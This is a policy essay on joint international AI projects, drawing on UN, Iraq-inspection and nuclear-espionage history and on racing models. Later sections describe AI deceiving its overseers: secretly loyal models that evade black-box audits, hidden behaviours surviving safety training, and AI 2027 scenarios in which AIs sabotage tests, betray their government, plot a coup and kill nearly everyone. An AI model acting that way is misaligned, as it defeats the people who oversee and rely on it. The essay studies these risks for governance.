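Khrushchev reportedly told the journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961) replied that officials could still do their work without favouring any country. He relied on institutional safeguards as well as good character. The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from governments, the Secretary-General appoints them, and most then had permanent jobs. An official on loan from his government for a year or two would depend on it for his next job, so Hammarskjöld warned against filling more than about a third of posts this way.

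Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash that September. The next month the Soviet Union dropped the troika and proposed a single acting head with three deputies, none of whom would have a veto.

Soviet officials at the UN seem to have behaved much as Khrushchev would have expected. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) counted 773 Soviet citizens in the UN and its agencies, including 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency. It estimated that a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. Soviet staff often came on short contracts between jobs in Soviet ministries, and the Soviet mission reviewed their work. They had to hand over their whole UN salary to the mission, which paid them roughly what its own diplomats earned.

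American intelligence agencies prepared that report, so it is hardly impartial. But UN officials told the New York Times that the Soviet bloc staff's loyalty to their governments had long been an open secret (Sciolino, *Spying at the U.N.*). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites the memoir of Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet official at the UN who defected. Shevchenko wrote that at least 21 of the 28 Soviet bloc staff in one sensitive unit spent some of their working hours on intelligence.

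The United States did not fully respect the staff's independence either. In 1952 and 1953 it investigated the loyalty of Americans in the Secretariat. The UN replied that dismissing people on a government's suspicion alone would amount to taking instructions from that government. In the 1980s the State Department restricted UN employees from six countries, including the Soviet Union, to within 25 miles of headquarters. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ordering Drastic Cuts in Soviet U.N. Staff* put the number affected at about 500.

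Some of what the Soviet officials did would be useful in a joint AI project. They gave Moscow early warning of what the Secretariat was planning, which is what a government afraid of a secret breakthrough would want. They did more harm when they influenced the Secretariat's work. The Senate committee complained, for example, that Soviet officials had edited the UN's news summaries to make the United States look bad.

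A joint project could let governments send observers who openly report home, but keep those observers out of jobs that involve changing the model or its security. Those jobs could go to long-term employees whose pay and careers no government controls. This would reduce governments' influence over these employees, but a government could still put pressure on an employee whose parents or children live in its country.

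### Spying through the Iraq inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Hans Blix, who ran the organisation that replaced it, explains in *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* (2000) that UNSCOM depended on a limited number of governments for staff and equipment.

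In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its office in Baghdad. They also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders, according to a Washington Post investigation that Springer describes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNSCOM reportedly did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. A White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but would not discuss whether it had been hidden from UNSCOM (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

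A separate American operation had intercepted Iraqi radio traffic at UNSCOM's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave UNSCOM the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Information the United States gained through UNSCOM's work reportedly helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

Iraq had already stopped cooperating and the inspectors had left just before the strikes, so the spying did not end the inspections. But it gave Iraq a good argument against letting the same people back in. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports of spying might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. According to RFE/RL, in January 1999 Russia and China were calling for a new chief inspector, and France wanted a system that did not use officials lent by governments.

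A review panel told the UN Security Council that inspectors should work directly for the UN where possible and buy their equipment independently. It also said that dealings with intelligence agencies should be "one-way only", with inspectors receiving information but giving none back. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, which had its own staff and funding from Iraqi oil sales. Blix promised that it would not eavesdrop. Inspectors returned to Iraq only in November 2002, nearly four years after they had left, mainly because Iraq refused to admit them. The scandal had made that refusal easier to defend.

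Governments would be even more tempted to use the inspectors of an AI agreement as spies, because inspectors might need to see code, training records or the weights themselves to check what a data centre is doing. In Baghdad, Americans both installed and operated the monitoring equipment. If technicians from rival countries had to install such equipment together, and could take it apart whenever they liked, one of them would find it much harder to hide an antenna in it.

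### Germany's radar crews

NATO's AWACS aircraft, which watch the sky by radar and direct other planes, have multinational crews, so each government can withhold its people from a mission it opposes. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, Germany threatened to stop supporting surveillance flights over Turkey if Turkey sent large numbers of troops into Iraq (Deutsche Welle's *Germany to End AWACS Missions If Turkey Enters War* (2003)).

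In 2011 Germany abstained when the UN Security Council voted to authorise force to protect civilians in Libya. Westerwelle (2011), in *Speech by Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle to the German Bundestag*, cited the risk of escalation and said that no German soldiers would take part. Germany withdrew several ships and took 60 to 70 people off radar flights over the Mediterranean, according to SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011).

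NATO soon found a way around this with Germany's help. The German parliament voted by 407 to 113 to send 300 soldiers to crew radar aircraft over Afghanistan, which freed other countries' crews for Libya (Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011)). The defence minister called this "a real easing of the burden on NATO" (The Local's *German warships won't enforce Libyan embargo* (2011)). Radar aircraft directed the air operation over Libya until its last night in October, by which time NATO aircraft had made more than 26,500 flights (NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011)).

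Germany could make the operation more awkward but not stop it, because the aircraft stayed with NATO and other countries had trained crews. The German government also did not want to stop it. A more hostile member could have caused more trouble by withdrawing its people without warning during a crisis, or by telling them to stay and sabotage the equipment.

A state that seized a joint data centre would need to replace foreign staff who left. Suppose the centre employs 100 engineers, half of them from the host country, and needs at least 60 to keep running. If all the foreign engineers left, the host would be only ten short, and it could probably find ten at its own companies. Members could make this harder by reserving some essential skills for foreign staff, but that would conflict with the aim of teaching every member how to build the system.

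### Fuchs and Khan

The staff of a joint project can also leak its secrets to states outside it, as Klaus Fuchs did. He joined the German Communist Party in 1930, fled to England in 1933 and became a British citizen in 1942. MI5, the British security service, had concerns about him, but the physicist who recruited him to Britain's bomb project vouched for him, and he got his clearance (Kassimeris and Price, 2023, *What did you do to them Klaus?*). The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted the scientists it sent them.

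Nineteen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) notes that the Americans kept them out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry. This did little to limit what one of them, Klaus Fuchs, could learn about the bomb's design. Los Alamos National Laboratory says he "knew as much as anyone" about the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. He passed what he knew to the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, some experts think he sped up the Soviet bomb by one or two years.

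MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. His arrest in 1950 badly damaged relations with the United States, just when Britain hoped to restore atomic cooperation. It also hurt scientists who had done nothing wrong. Kassimeris and Price describe how MI5 intercepted the letters and calls of Fuchs's colleagues, and how some scientists lost access to secret work because of stricter vetting.

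A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose network later supplied Iran, took his first secrets from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German partnership that enriched uranium in centrifuges. In May 1972 he joined a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo without clearance but with his employer's consent, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005).

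In late 1974 Khan got 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German centrifuge designs because the Dutch needed someone to translate them. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978. Dutch intelligence had suspected him for years, but American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep watching him.

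The partners could not count on hearing about the theft promptly. Hansard (1980) records a British member of parliament asking why the Dutch had not told Britain about the breach for four years. The prime minister replied that she had received a Dutch report in confidence and could not discuss its findings.

In both cases, one partner's secrets leaked through someone another partner had let in. The risk grows quickly with the number of staff. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, a laboratory with 200 employees has an 18% chance of employing at least one. If five such laboratories merge, the chance rises to 63%, and a spy may then have access to the work of all five.

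The obvious defence against leaks is to limit what each person can see. When France replaced its enrichment plant at Tricastin, it used centrifuges that the plant's operators could run but not open. This makes another theft like Khan's less likely. In a joint AI project, though, a member whose engineers could not look inside the system would have to trust its partners' account of what it contained. Two rivals could accept some leaks to each other, since the project is meant to keep them equally capable, but both would be worse off if the secrets reached a terrorist group.

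### Foreign researchers at AI companies

American AI research is already multinational. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied who wrote leading AI papers in 2022 and found that slightly more of the top researchers at American institutions had come from China than from the United States. Their presence gave China no control over American AI. A Chinese-born researcher in California usually works for a company and has no duty to tell Beijing anything. If a joint project wanted its staff to reassure their governments, it would have to give some of them an explicit right to report home.

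Governments and companies have been moving in the opposite direction. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while working with start-ups in China. The Financial Times had reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other companies were screening staff more strictly over fears of Chinese spying.

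American export rules can also apply inside a laboratory. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as exporting it to that person's country, unless the employee is a permanent resident of the United States or has certain other protected status. If Washington put frontier training methods on its control list, some of OpenSeek's Chinese researchers would need a licence to read their American colleagues' work. On the Chinese side, The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports and could not travel freely.

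Both governments would therefore have to undo some of their precautions before a merger like OpenSeek could begin. They would then have to agree on whom to trust. If each vetted only its own citizens, the Americans would be relying on Chinese security checks, as they relied on British checks for Fuchs. If each could reject the other's candidates, either government could keep out spies, but also anyone likely to notice something suspicious.

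### When AI does most of the work

Multinational staff can restrain their hosts only while the project needs them. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

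These numbers suggest that a small group could do work that used to require a large one. They don't mean that Anthropic could do without nine tenths of its engineers, since choosing what to build and checking the result may be the hardest parts. But if AI cut the number of engineers the joint data centre needed from 60 to 30, the host's 50 engineers could run it without any foreigners. A government planning a seizure would also have fewer people to persuade, and fewer who might refuse or warn the other members.

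The remaining staff would also see less of the work. An engineer who carefully read all of her own code in 2024 could read only about 2% of today's output in the same time. A hidden change that favoured one member would be easier to miss.

However, having fewer staff would make leaks less likely. If each employee has the same one-in-1,000 chance of being a spy, a laboratory with 50 people has only a 5% chance of employing one. With so few staff, the members could also vet each person very thoroughly.

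A joint project could give reviewers from rival countries shared control over the few steps that still needed human approval, such as releasing a new model or changing its training. The machines would have to enforce this, perhaps by requiring each reviewer's key, because otherwise the host could skip the review. The reviewers would also need AI to help them read the large amount of code, and an AI with hidden loyalties could mislead them.

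## Whether one AI can serve several states

The members of a joint project would share an AI that has to act even when they want different things. If they can't agree on how it should act then, they may prefer to build separate systems and race each other. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, warned that this could happen to two nations considering a shared AI, and thought it more likely if the terms were hard to negotiate.

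### Why equal weights waste something

Two equal partners might tell the AI to give their interests equal weight permanently. John Harsanyi proved that if the partners have the same beliefs about the world, fixed weights are enough to produce an efficient policy, meaning one that can't be made better for one partner without making it worse for the other. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that fixed weights can fail to produce one when the partners disagree about what will happen.

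In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they have not yet seen. Each values half the cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. A robot that weighs their interests equally cuts the cake in half, so each gets 20. If the robot instead treats the colour as a bet and gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

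In general, an efficient AI multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner had assigned to what the AI has since observed. It also uses each owner's beliefs to judge which actions would be good for that owner.

Suppose two states start with weights of 50:50 and disagree about whether a new kind of reactor will work. One gives it a 90% chance and the other 30%. If the reactor works, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 75:25 after scaling to add up to 100.

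| | Optimistic state's weight | Sceptical state's weight |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor works | 75% | 25% |
| The reactor fails | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Average that each state expects for itself | 69% | 69% |

Both can accept this beforehand because each expects to end up with more than half the weight. Suppose the AI will divide some income, and each state values every doubling of its share equally. The efficient split then gives each state a share equal to its weight. By its own forecast, the optimistic state would find this as good as a guaranteed 63% of the income, and the sceptical state as good as a guaranteed 60%. A fixed 50:50 rule gives each only 50%. The extra gain is partly an illusion, since the forecasts can't both be right, but it could still persuade both governments to sign.

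### Why the loser may leave

Once the reactor works, the sceptical state has lost its bet and has only 25% of the weight. Critch and Russell note that their result helps only if the owners will still "uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled". In the worked example from the start, each state could get 4 of the 10 at stake by fighting. If the AI divided the 10 according to the weights, the sceptical state would get only 2.5, so it would rather fight.

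Losses also compound. After three separate events that each state had forecast this way, the weights would be about 96:4. The members could cap the shift at 60:40 so that the loser would never do better by fighting, but doing so would mean giving up some of the gain.

The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs, but governments often hide their forecasts. A state that stood to gain weight if the reactor worked might also give the AI false reports about it. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where the owners keep some control over the AI after building it, which is normal for a joint project.

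Later research has mostly studied how an AI can stay loyal to one principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a 75-item test of agents that represent one party while talking to another, such as a vendor. *Loyal Agents* (2026) covers training agents to protect their principal's interests and information under pressure. This work could help a state that wants an AI to negotiate for it, but a joint AI would have all its owners as principals. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that deciding whose interests come first is partly a political choice, so engineering alone won't settle it.

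### A specification that forbids favourites

Members might find it easier to agree on what the AI must never do. AI companies already train models to follow written specifications, and a joint one could forbid loyalty to any single country. The AI would then refuse to help one member spy on another, or to change a future model's goals without every member's approval.

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a similar arrangement inside the United States. A committee of company executives and government officials must approve any change to the specification. Every member can read the logs of what the others ask the AI, so none of them can secretly use it to plot against the rest. States would probably resist sharing their logs on military questions.

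A ban on favourites also leaves hard cases. Suppose one member asks the AI to find security flaws in software that both countries use. That member could use the answer to protect its own networks or to attack its partner's. Reporting the flaws to both members at the same time seems fairest, but the specification would have to require it. In *AI 2027* the committee asks whether the specification should balance everyone's interests and who counts as "everyone", but mostly avoids answering.

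If the members can't agree on one specification, they could adjust a shared base model into national versions, as Goldstein and Salib propose. Each government would have an AI that served it, and diplomats would again have to resolve conflicts between states. But no version would restrain its own government, and all of them might inherit a hidden flaw from the base model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research from 2024 in which hidden behaviours survived later safety training, so a state could not count on its own safety training to remove such a flaw.

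### AI that follows a treaty

States could also keep separate AIs and make all of them obey the same treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. If the United States promised not to attack China's power grid, for example, its AI would refuse an order to attack it.

They think AI could otherwise make treaties less credible. A loyal AI with no respect for law might break a treaty without orders because it thought its government would benefit, and the other side could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. Such an AI would also be less likely than a human official to refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press.

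Before acting, a treaty-following agent would find the relevant clauses, compare plausible readings, estimate the chance that its plan broke the treaty, and refuse if that chance was above an agreed level. In 2025, judges at an international law competition gave AI-written submissions average to superior marks, though they found the legal analysis in them weaker than their organisation. Models have improved since, so reading a treaty is probably not the main difficulty.

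A bigger problem is that an AI may choose readings that suit its own government, and its written reasoning may not show how it really reached them. Rivals would be especially suspicious if that government had built the AI. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could test the agents until everyone accepted their readings. This is a sensible start, although it covers only the cases the testers think of.

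A government that held the weights could also retrain its agents, or give a forbidden job to an AI the treaty did not cover. Treaty-following AI would therefore make a promise harder to break secretly, but it would not bind a determined state unless others shared custody of the weights.

### The treaty enforcer in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* goes further and imagines an AI that enforces the treaty against its own owners. In one of the scenario's two endings, an American and a Chinese superintelligence together design a successor called Consensus-1. Its first duty is to uphold the treaty, even if it is later ordered or retrained to do otherwise. The two countries then gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only this AI.

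If a country broke the deal after replacing 30% of its chips, it would have to fight that 30% of its own systems as well as its rival. Each country could hide some data centres, but the AI running the rest of its systems would have a duty to find them. If this worked, it would largely solve the commitment problem, because a government could no longer simply change its mind. The deal would still need protection early on, when few of the new chips were in place.

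The scenario also shows how badly this could go. In this ending, the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government, and the public treaty hides a deal between the two AIs, which plan a coup that topples the Chinese government. In the other ending, both parent AIs have their own goals, and the Consensus-1 they design kills nearly everyone. AI 2027 presents both endings as forecasts and recommends neither. It predicts that aligning a superintelligence to a treaty will be easy once researchers can align one to any specification, but nobody can do that yet.

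The members also face a dilemma that better alignment would not remove. If people can correct the AI, a member that seizes it may be able to change it for its own benefit. If nobody can, a mistake in the treaty may be permanent. The members could require enough of them to supply their keys before any retraining, but this would work only if the AI accepted the result.

### Hidden loyalties

Whoever trains a shared AI might secretly make it serve one country. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its users or auditors. Such a model could do as much damage as a seizure, without anyone having to overpower guards. The risk of a hidden loyalty would count towards the same limit as the risk of seizure. In the worked example, that limit can be as low as about one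 in six.

*AI Integrity* (2026) considers that foreign states, insiders or misaligned AI, as well as the official trainer, might compromise a model. An honest government could therefore give its partners a compromised model without knowing it. A model can also favour someone without anyone intending it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. The company said it had not intended this.

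Auditors can't yet rule out hidden loyalties in a model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that favoured a particular actor only in certain situations. Auditors who could only question the models from outside rarely found the loyalty. They did better when told whom the model might favour, which is encouraging for a joint project because the members are the obvious actors to check. But ordinary models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal, so an audit could lead to a false accusation.

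These were fairly small models with narrow loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods could produce a model that decides for itself when and how to help its secret principal.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and found that a tool's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. A newer method, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), finds some hidden behaviours without knowing what triggers them. It has worked in controlled settings, but researchers have not yet compared it with other methods. For now, an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviours.

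Rivals may also distrust each other's tests. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats warn China that its AI is probably misaligned and offer tests that China can run itself. China's older models build and run them, and the AI passes. The Americans suspect that the AI has sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to get their testing tools from a different source than the AI. In a joint project, each member could bring its own testing tools.

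### What members could check together

Members could learn more by watching the training itself. The trainer would declare its data and methods and save snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors could then choose pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random and repeat the training between them, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes.

Suppose the training is divided into 1,000 stretches and the trainer has secretly altered 10. Inspectors who repeated 50 of them would have a 40% chance of picking at least one altered stretch. If they repeated 200, the chance would rise to 89%, but the check would need about a fifth as much compute as the original training.

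Repeating a training run doesn't give exactly the same result, so a trainer might hide a small change among the normal differences. *PoTS* (2025) proposes that an auditor measure these differences in its own runs and check the trainer's work during training, to catch tampering early. Researchers had done few experiments on such checks by mid-2025. One safeguard, shuffling the data at random, does not work when the model helps generate its own training data.

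A secure record of the training run could help too. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate that could let members check for undeclared data even if they saw only the finished weights. Members who also saw the training data and methods could check whether the trainer had left out data it claimed to use.

These checks would show that the model came from the declared recipe, but the recipe itself could contain the hidden loyalty. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the model. But data that looks harmless can sometimes pass on a trait, so experts from every member could read all of it and still miss something.

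Members would also need to know that the model in use was the one they had checked. They could compare digital fingerprints of the weights at each stage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that making this practical would take one to four years. Even then, members would have to trust the chips that reported the fingerprints.

None of this would reveal a parallel project. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that monitoring chips can't show what happens in data centres that don't use them.

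## Whether shared control makes AI development safer or riskier

Even if partners solved every problem of trust, they could still build an AI that none of them can control. The system might pursue goals its makers never intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. Rendall and colleagues count loss of control as one of three dangers of a race to superintelligence, along with losing the race and starting a war. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

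Supporters of joint projects think partners who have stopped racing can take more care, pool their safety research and check each other's work. Critics expect slow decisions, more leaks and too much power in one place.

### How racing lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety level 0.6 scores 0.9, and if it wins there is a 40% chance of disaster.

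Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, so the extra risk from the cut lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1, so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

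The formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest merging teams, which could reduce the number of teams and the enmity between them. A single team would have no reason to cut corners, so its risk in the model would be zero, but only because the model assumes that a fully careful team always avoids disaster. If a fully careful team had only a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, and less careful teams' chances shrank in proportion, the teams would choose the same safety levels as before. The risk would then be 59% with two bitter rivals who knew each other's capabilities, and 30% with a single team.

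The effect of a merger also depends on who joins. An allied project that absorbed the American companies but left China outside would be a bit like going from five competing teams to two. Adding Canada and New Zealand would make little difference, because neither is racing to build frontier AI.

### When knowing more is dangerous

The table also shows that information can make a race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader reduces its safety precautions if a rival is close behind. With e = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

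This is awkward for a project like OpenSeek, which is supposed to keep its partners equal. If the project broke up and the partners began to race, they would know they were equally capable, which is the worst case in the model.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that this result depends on how much a small lead matters. In their version, the team with the lower score can still win by luck. When luck plays a large part, public information is safer than private information, because teams that know they are far behind stop taking risks and close rivals gain little by cutting corners. Private information becomes safer once a small lead matters enough, which in their main example is when a team ahead by 0.1 would win about 65% of the time.

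They use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can also do harm. The Soviet Union boasted of missiles it didn't have, and the United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had only four. The example fits the model only loosely, since building too many missiles is different from building them carelessly.

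Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. In the simplest case, where enmity is at its maximum and both sides' work matters equally, safety can fall by half. A joint project whose members kept parallel projects at home would have this problem.

### Slowing down without a merger

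Rivals may be able to restrain themselves while staying separate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and racing together would raise both their profits by 10% a year, both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing when the effective risk from racing exceeds 5% a year.

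Each firm may still be tempted to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness helps in this model because firms can respond to what they see, whereas in the earlier models they choose their safety levels only once. This supports Plan A's demand for open research, as long as the limits on development hold.

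*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which rivals race no matter how bad the shared disaster would be, as long as the winner gains a large enough advantage. An intelligence explosion would probably make the real contest more like this model, since the loser might have no time to respond.

A partial deal might also work. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the trailing country stops pursuing a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader stops sharing, the trailing country can start racing again. But when the rewards of leadership are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

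A monopoly might not be very careful either. The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows in a model that two competing firms always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But the monopolist stops only when the percentage gain in profits from further progress is smaller than the added chance of disaster. It would continue, for example, if another month of development raised all future profits by 2% and carried a 1% risk of disaster. The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Governments might value their citizens' lives more highly, but they might also see more to gain than profit.

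### Spending a lead on caution

MacAskill's main safety argument for an allied project is that a monopoly could pause development. His plan for Forethought relies on training runs three to ten times larger than usual to get far enough ahead. He accepts that these runs would bring AGI sooner but thinks the extra control is worth it.

Whether shared control makes AI development safer or riskier depends on how rivals respond. If the largest training runs would otherwise grow threefold every year, a joint run ten times larger than the current largest would come about two years early. If rivals did not respond, the project could spend those two years studying a model much closer to AGI, and AGI would still arrive no earlier than it would have otherwise. But if China matched the larger runs, both sides would reach the dangerous stage two years sooner, and neither could safely stop.

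Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, another of MacAskill's notes, proposes giving the project a monopoly only over large training runs meant to produce AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or help create something like an engineered pathogen. Companies could train other large models under supervision. Governments would use grants, prizes and promises to buy the results to speed up AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiating agreements. Most proposals, including one of MacAskill's own, put all training above some amount of compute under the project's control, which would hold back helpful AI along with the dangerous kind.

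Countries outside the project would then have less reason to race, because they would get many useful systems anyway. Some of these systems, such as an AI that finds treaties both sides would accept, might even be better to share with rivals than to withhold.

The two kinds of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that writes excellent software for banks can probably also write software for AI research, and outsiders might give a permitted model forbidden abilities through further training. MacAskill acknowledges both problems but thinks inspectors could manage without a precise definition, because very few companies can afford such large training runs and the penalties would be severe. His argument seems plausible for deliberate cheating, but less so for a company that simply improves its coding model every year.

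### Membership, monopoly and government control

MacAskill compares an allied project with three alternatives. He thinks it would restrain its leader better than an American government project and might have a larger lead, but would be more bureaucratic and harder to keep secure. Compared with regulated companies, it would be more likely to have a monopoly and could be better protected, but it might concentrate power and reduce innovation. A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but he thinks that governments are less likely to create one and that it could get stuck in the Security Council.

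These comparisons change several things at once, so it helps to separate them:

| Claim about safety | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| The developer can pause without a rival overtaking it | A monopoly that covers every serious rival, including China |
| Thieves find it harder to steal the weights | Government protection, which several private companies could also receive |
| Decisions take longer and more people can leak secrets | The number of members and how much access each one has |
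| No single leader can take control of the AI | Several members, with locks that actually work |
| Fewer outsiders can spot a mistake or expose wrongdoing | Monopoly |
| AGI arrives sooner | Larger training runs, whoever pays for them |

The United States could have a national monopoly on frontier AI development with no foreign members, or it could join an international project that had no monopoly. An allied project without China would end competition only among its members, so they might still feel too rushed to pause development.

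### One Western project or several

According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), merging the Western AI companies would reduce racing between them, although regulation could achieve some of this. Competition also sometimes makes companies safer, because they examine each other's products and want to look responsible. Pooling chips might lengthen the West's lead over China, or it might prompt China to merge its own companies and try harder to steal the weights.

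Shared control could also either strengthen or weaken security. A single joint project has fewer security systems that can fail, but it is a more tempting target and may employ more people. The leaks from Los Alamos and Urenco show how multinational staff can add to the risk of theft. A theft would make AI development less safe because the thief could run the model without safeguards and the project would lose some of the lead it had planned to use to proceed cautiously.

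The researchers tentatively conclude that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A company with competitors has to sell its best AI to keep up with them, whereas a single project could keep it for itself. Fewer outsiders would be able to expose a hidden loyalty, and the project might ignore its own checks once it was powerful enough.

MacAskill's answer is to put several governments in charge. In a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, he and Rose Hadshar assume a 20% chance that any one democratic leader would try to make the project autocratic. If four leaders had to act together, the chance would fall to 0.16%. But this works only if no leader can act alone. If the host country's leader could bypass the shared controls half the time, the risk would be at least 10%.

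A reader replied that global governance should avoid any single point of failure. This argument is strong for abuse of power, because an honest project could resist a corrupt one, but weaker for accidents that harm everyone. If three separate projects each had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 27%, so a single project would be safer even with a 20% risk.

### Who can stop the work

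Slow decisions are dangerous if members have to agree to stop development, but they can be useful if members have to agree to continue it. If six of nine governments had to approve each stage of development, four worried governments could halt it. If a pause needed six approvals instead, four confident governments could keep the work going.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven measures for an American government project, most of which an international project could copy. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new powers, engineers would have to present evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to approve it. Any technical employee could stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Separate teams would audit the project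 and estimate its risks.

She argues that a single project could keep to its limits better than competing companies can. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy still allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. But she warns that a national project might also accept too much risk for fear of a foreign rival.

MacAskill's draft treaty only partly follows this approach. The allies could block a model's release. But starting another training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve one alone as long as it complied with the project's agreed safety policy.

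Sharing control could also conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the training computers from outside networks, which would rule out remote kill switches for the members. The members might instead physically deliver short-lived licences to the data centres, but that would involve more people and create more ways to cause an accidental shutdown. Letting any employee stop the training could also allow a member to use its staff to delay work it disliked.

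### What overseers can see

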